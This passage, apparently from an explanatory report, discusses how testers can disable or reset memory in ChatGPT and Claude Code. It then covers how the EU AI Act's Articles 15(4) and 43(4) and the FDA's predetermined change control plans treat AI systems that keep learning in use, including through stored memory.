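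Outside testers may find the "off" and "reset" versions hard to set up. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes separate settings for saved memories and past chats, so a tester has to switch off both. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes temporary chats that don't use memory. Resetting is harder. OpenAI warns that the same information may be in saved memories, chats, files and connected apps, and that deletion can take time, so a new account may be safer. Claude Code's notes are ordinary text files that a tester can copy, delete and restore, but the shared instruction files have to be handled separately.

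### Legal rules for systems that change

The EU AI Act has two rules for systems that continue to learn once they are on the market. Both cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Article 15(4) requires developers to design a learning system to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

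A conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

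Oxford AIGI argues that current laws assume a clear line between development and use. Article 43(4) is a partial exception because it lets a provider get approval for a planned range of changes. But a provider can describe only the changes it can predict, so the rule depends on the kind of forecasting that Pacchiardi and colleagues want to develop.

The Act doesn't specify whether learning from context counts as learning. Its introductory text explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use, which could include an agent with stored memory. A recruitment agent that saved notes on its own rejections and reread them before the next decision would also have the feedback loop that Article 15(4) describes. On a narrower reading, only a change to the model counts as learning, and memory is just another input. That reading is easier to defend when the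 adaptation ends with the session.

Even on the narrow reading, the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and providers to monitor them after sale. These duties apply whatever causes the behaviour to change, including learning from context.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which became final in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The guidance isn't binding, but the plans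 have a basis in US law.

The recommended protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates, which suits a manufacturer that issues new versions of a model. It fits in-context change poorly, because a device could save a note one day and use it for a patient the next, with no retraining and no update to validate. A manufacturer could treat memory as part of the original device and test it over many histories, but the guidance doesn't set out how to do that. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that comes closer to covering in-context change. In it, Vokinger and colleagues suggest repeating standard tests on medical devices while they learn.

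Probably none of these special rules would apply to the refund agent, because it is not a medical device and the Act does not classify handling returns as a high-risk use.
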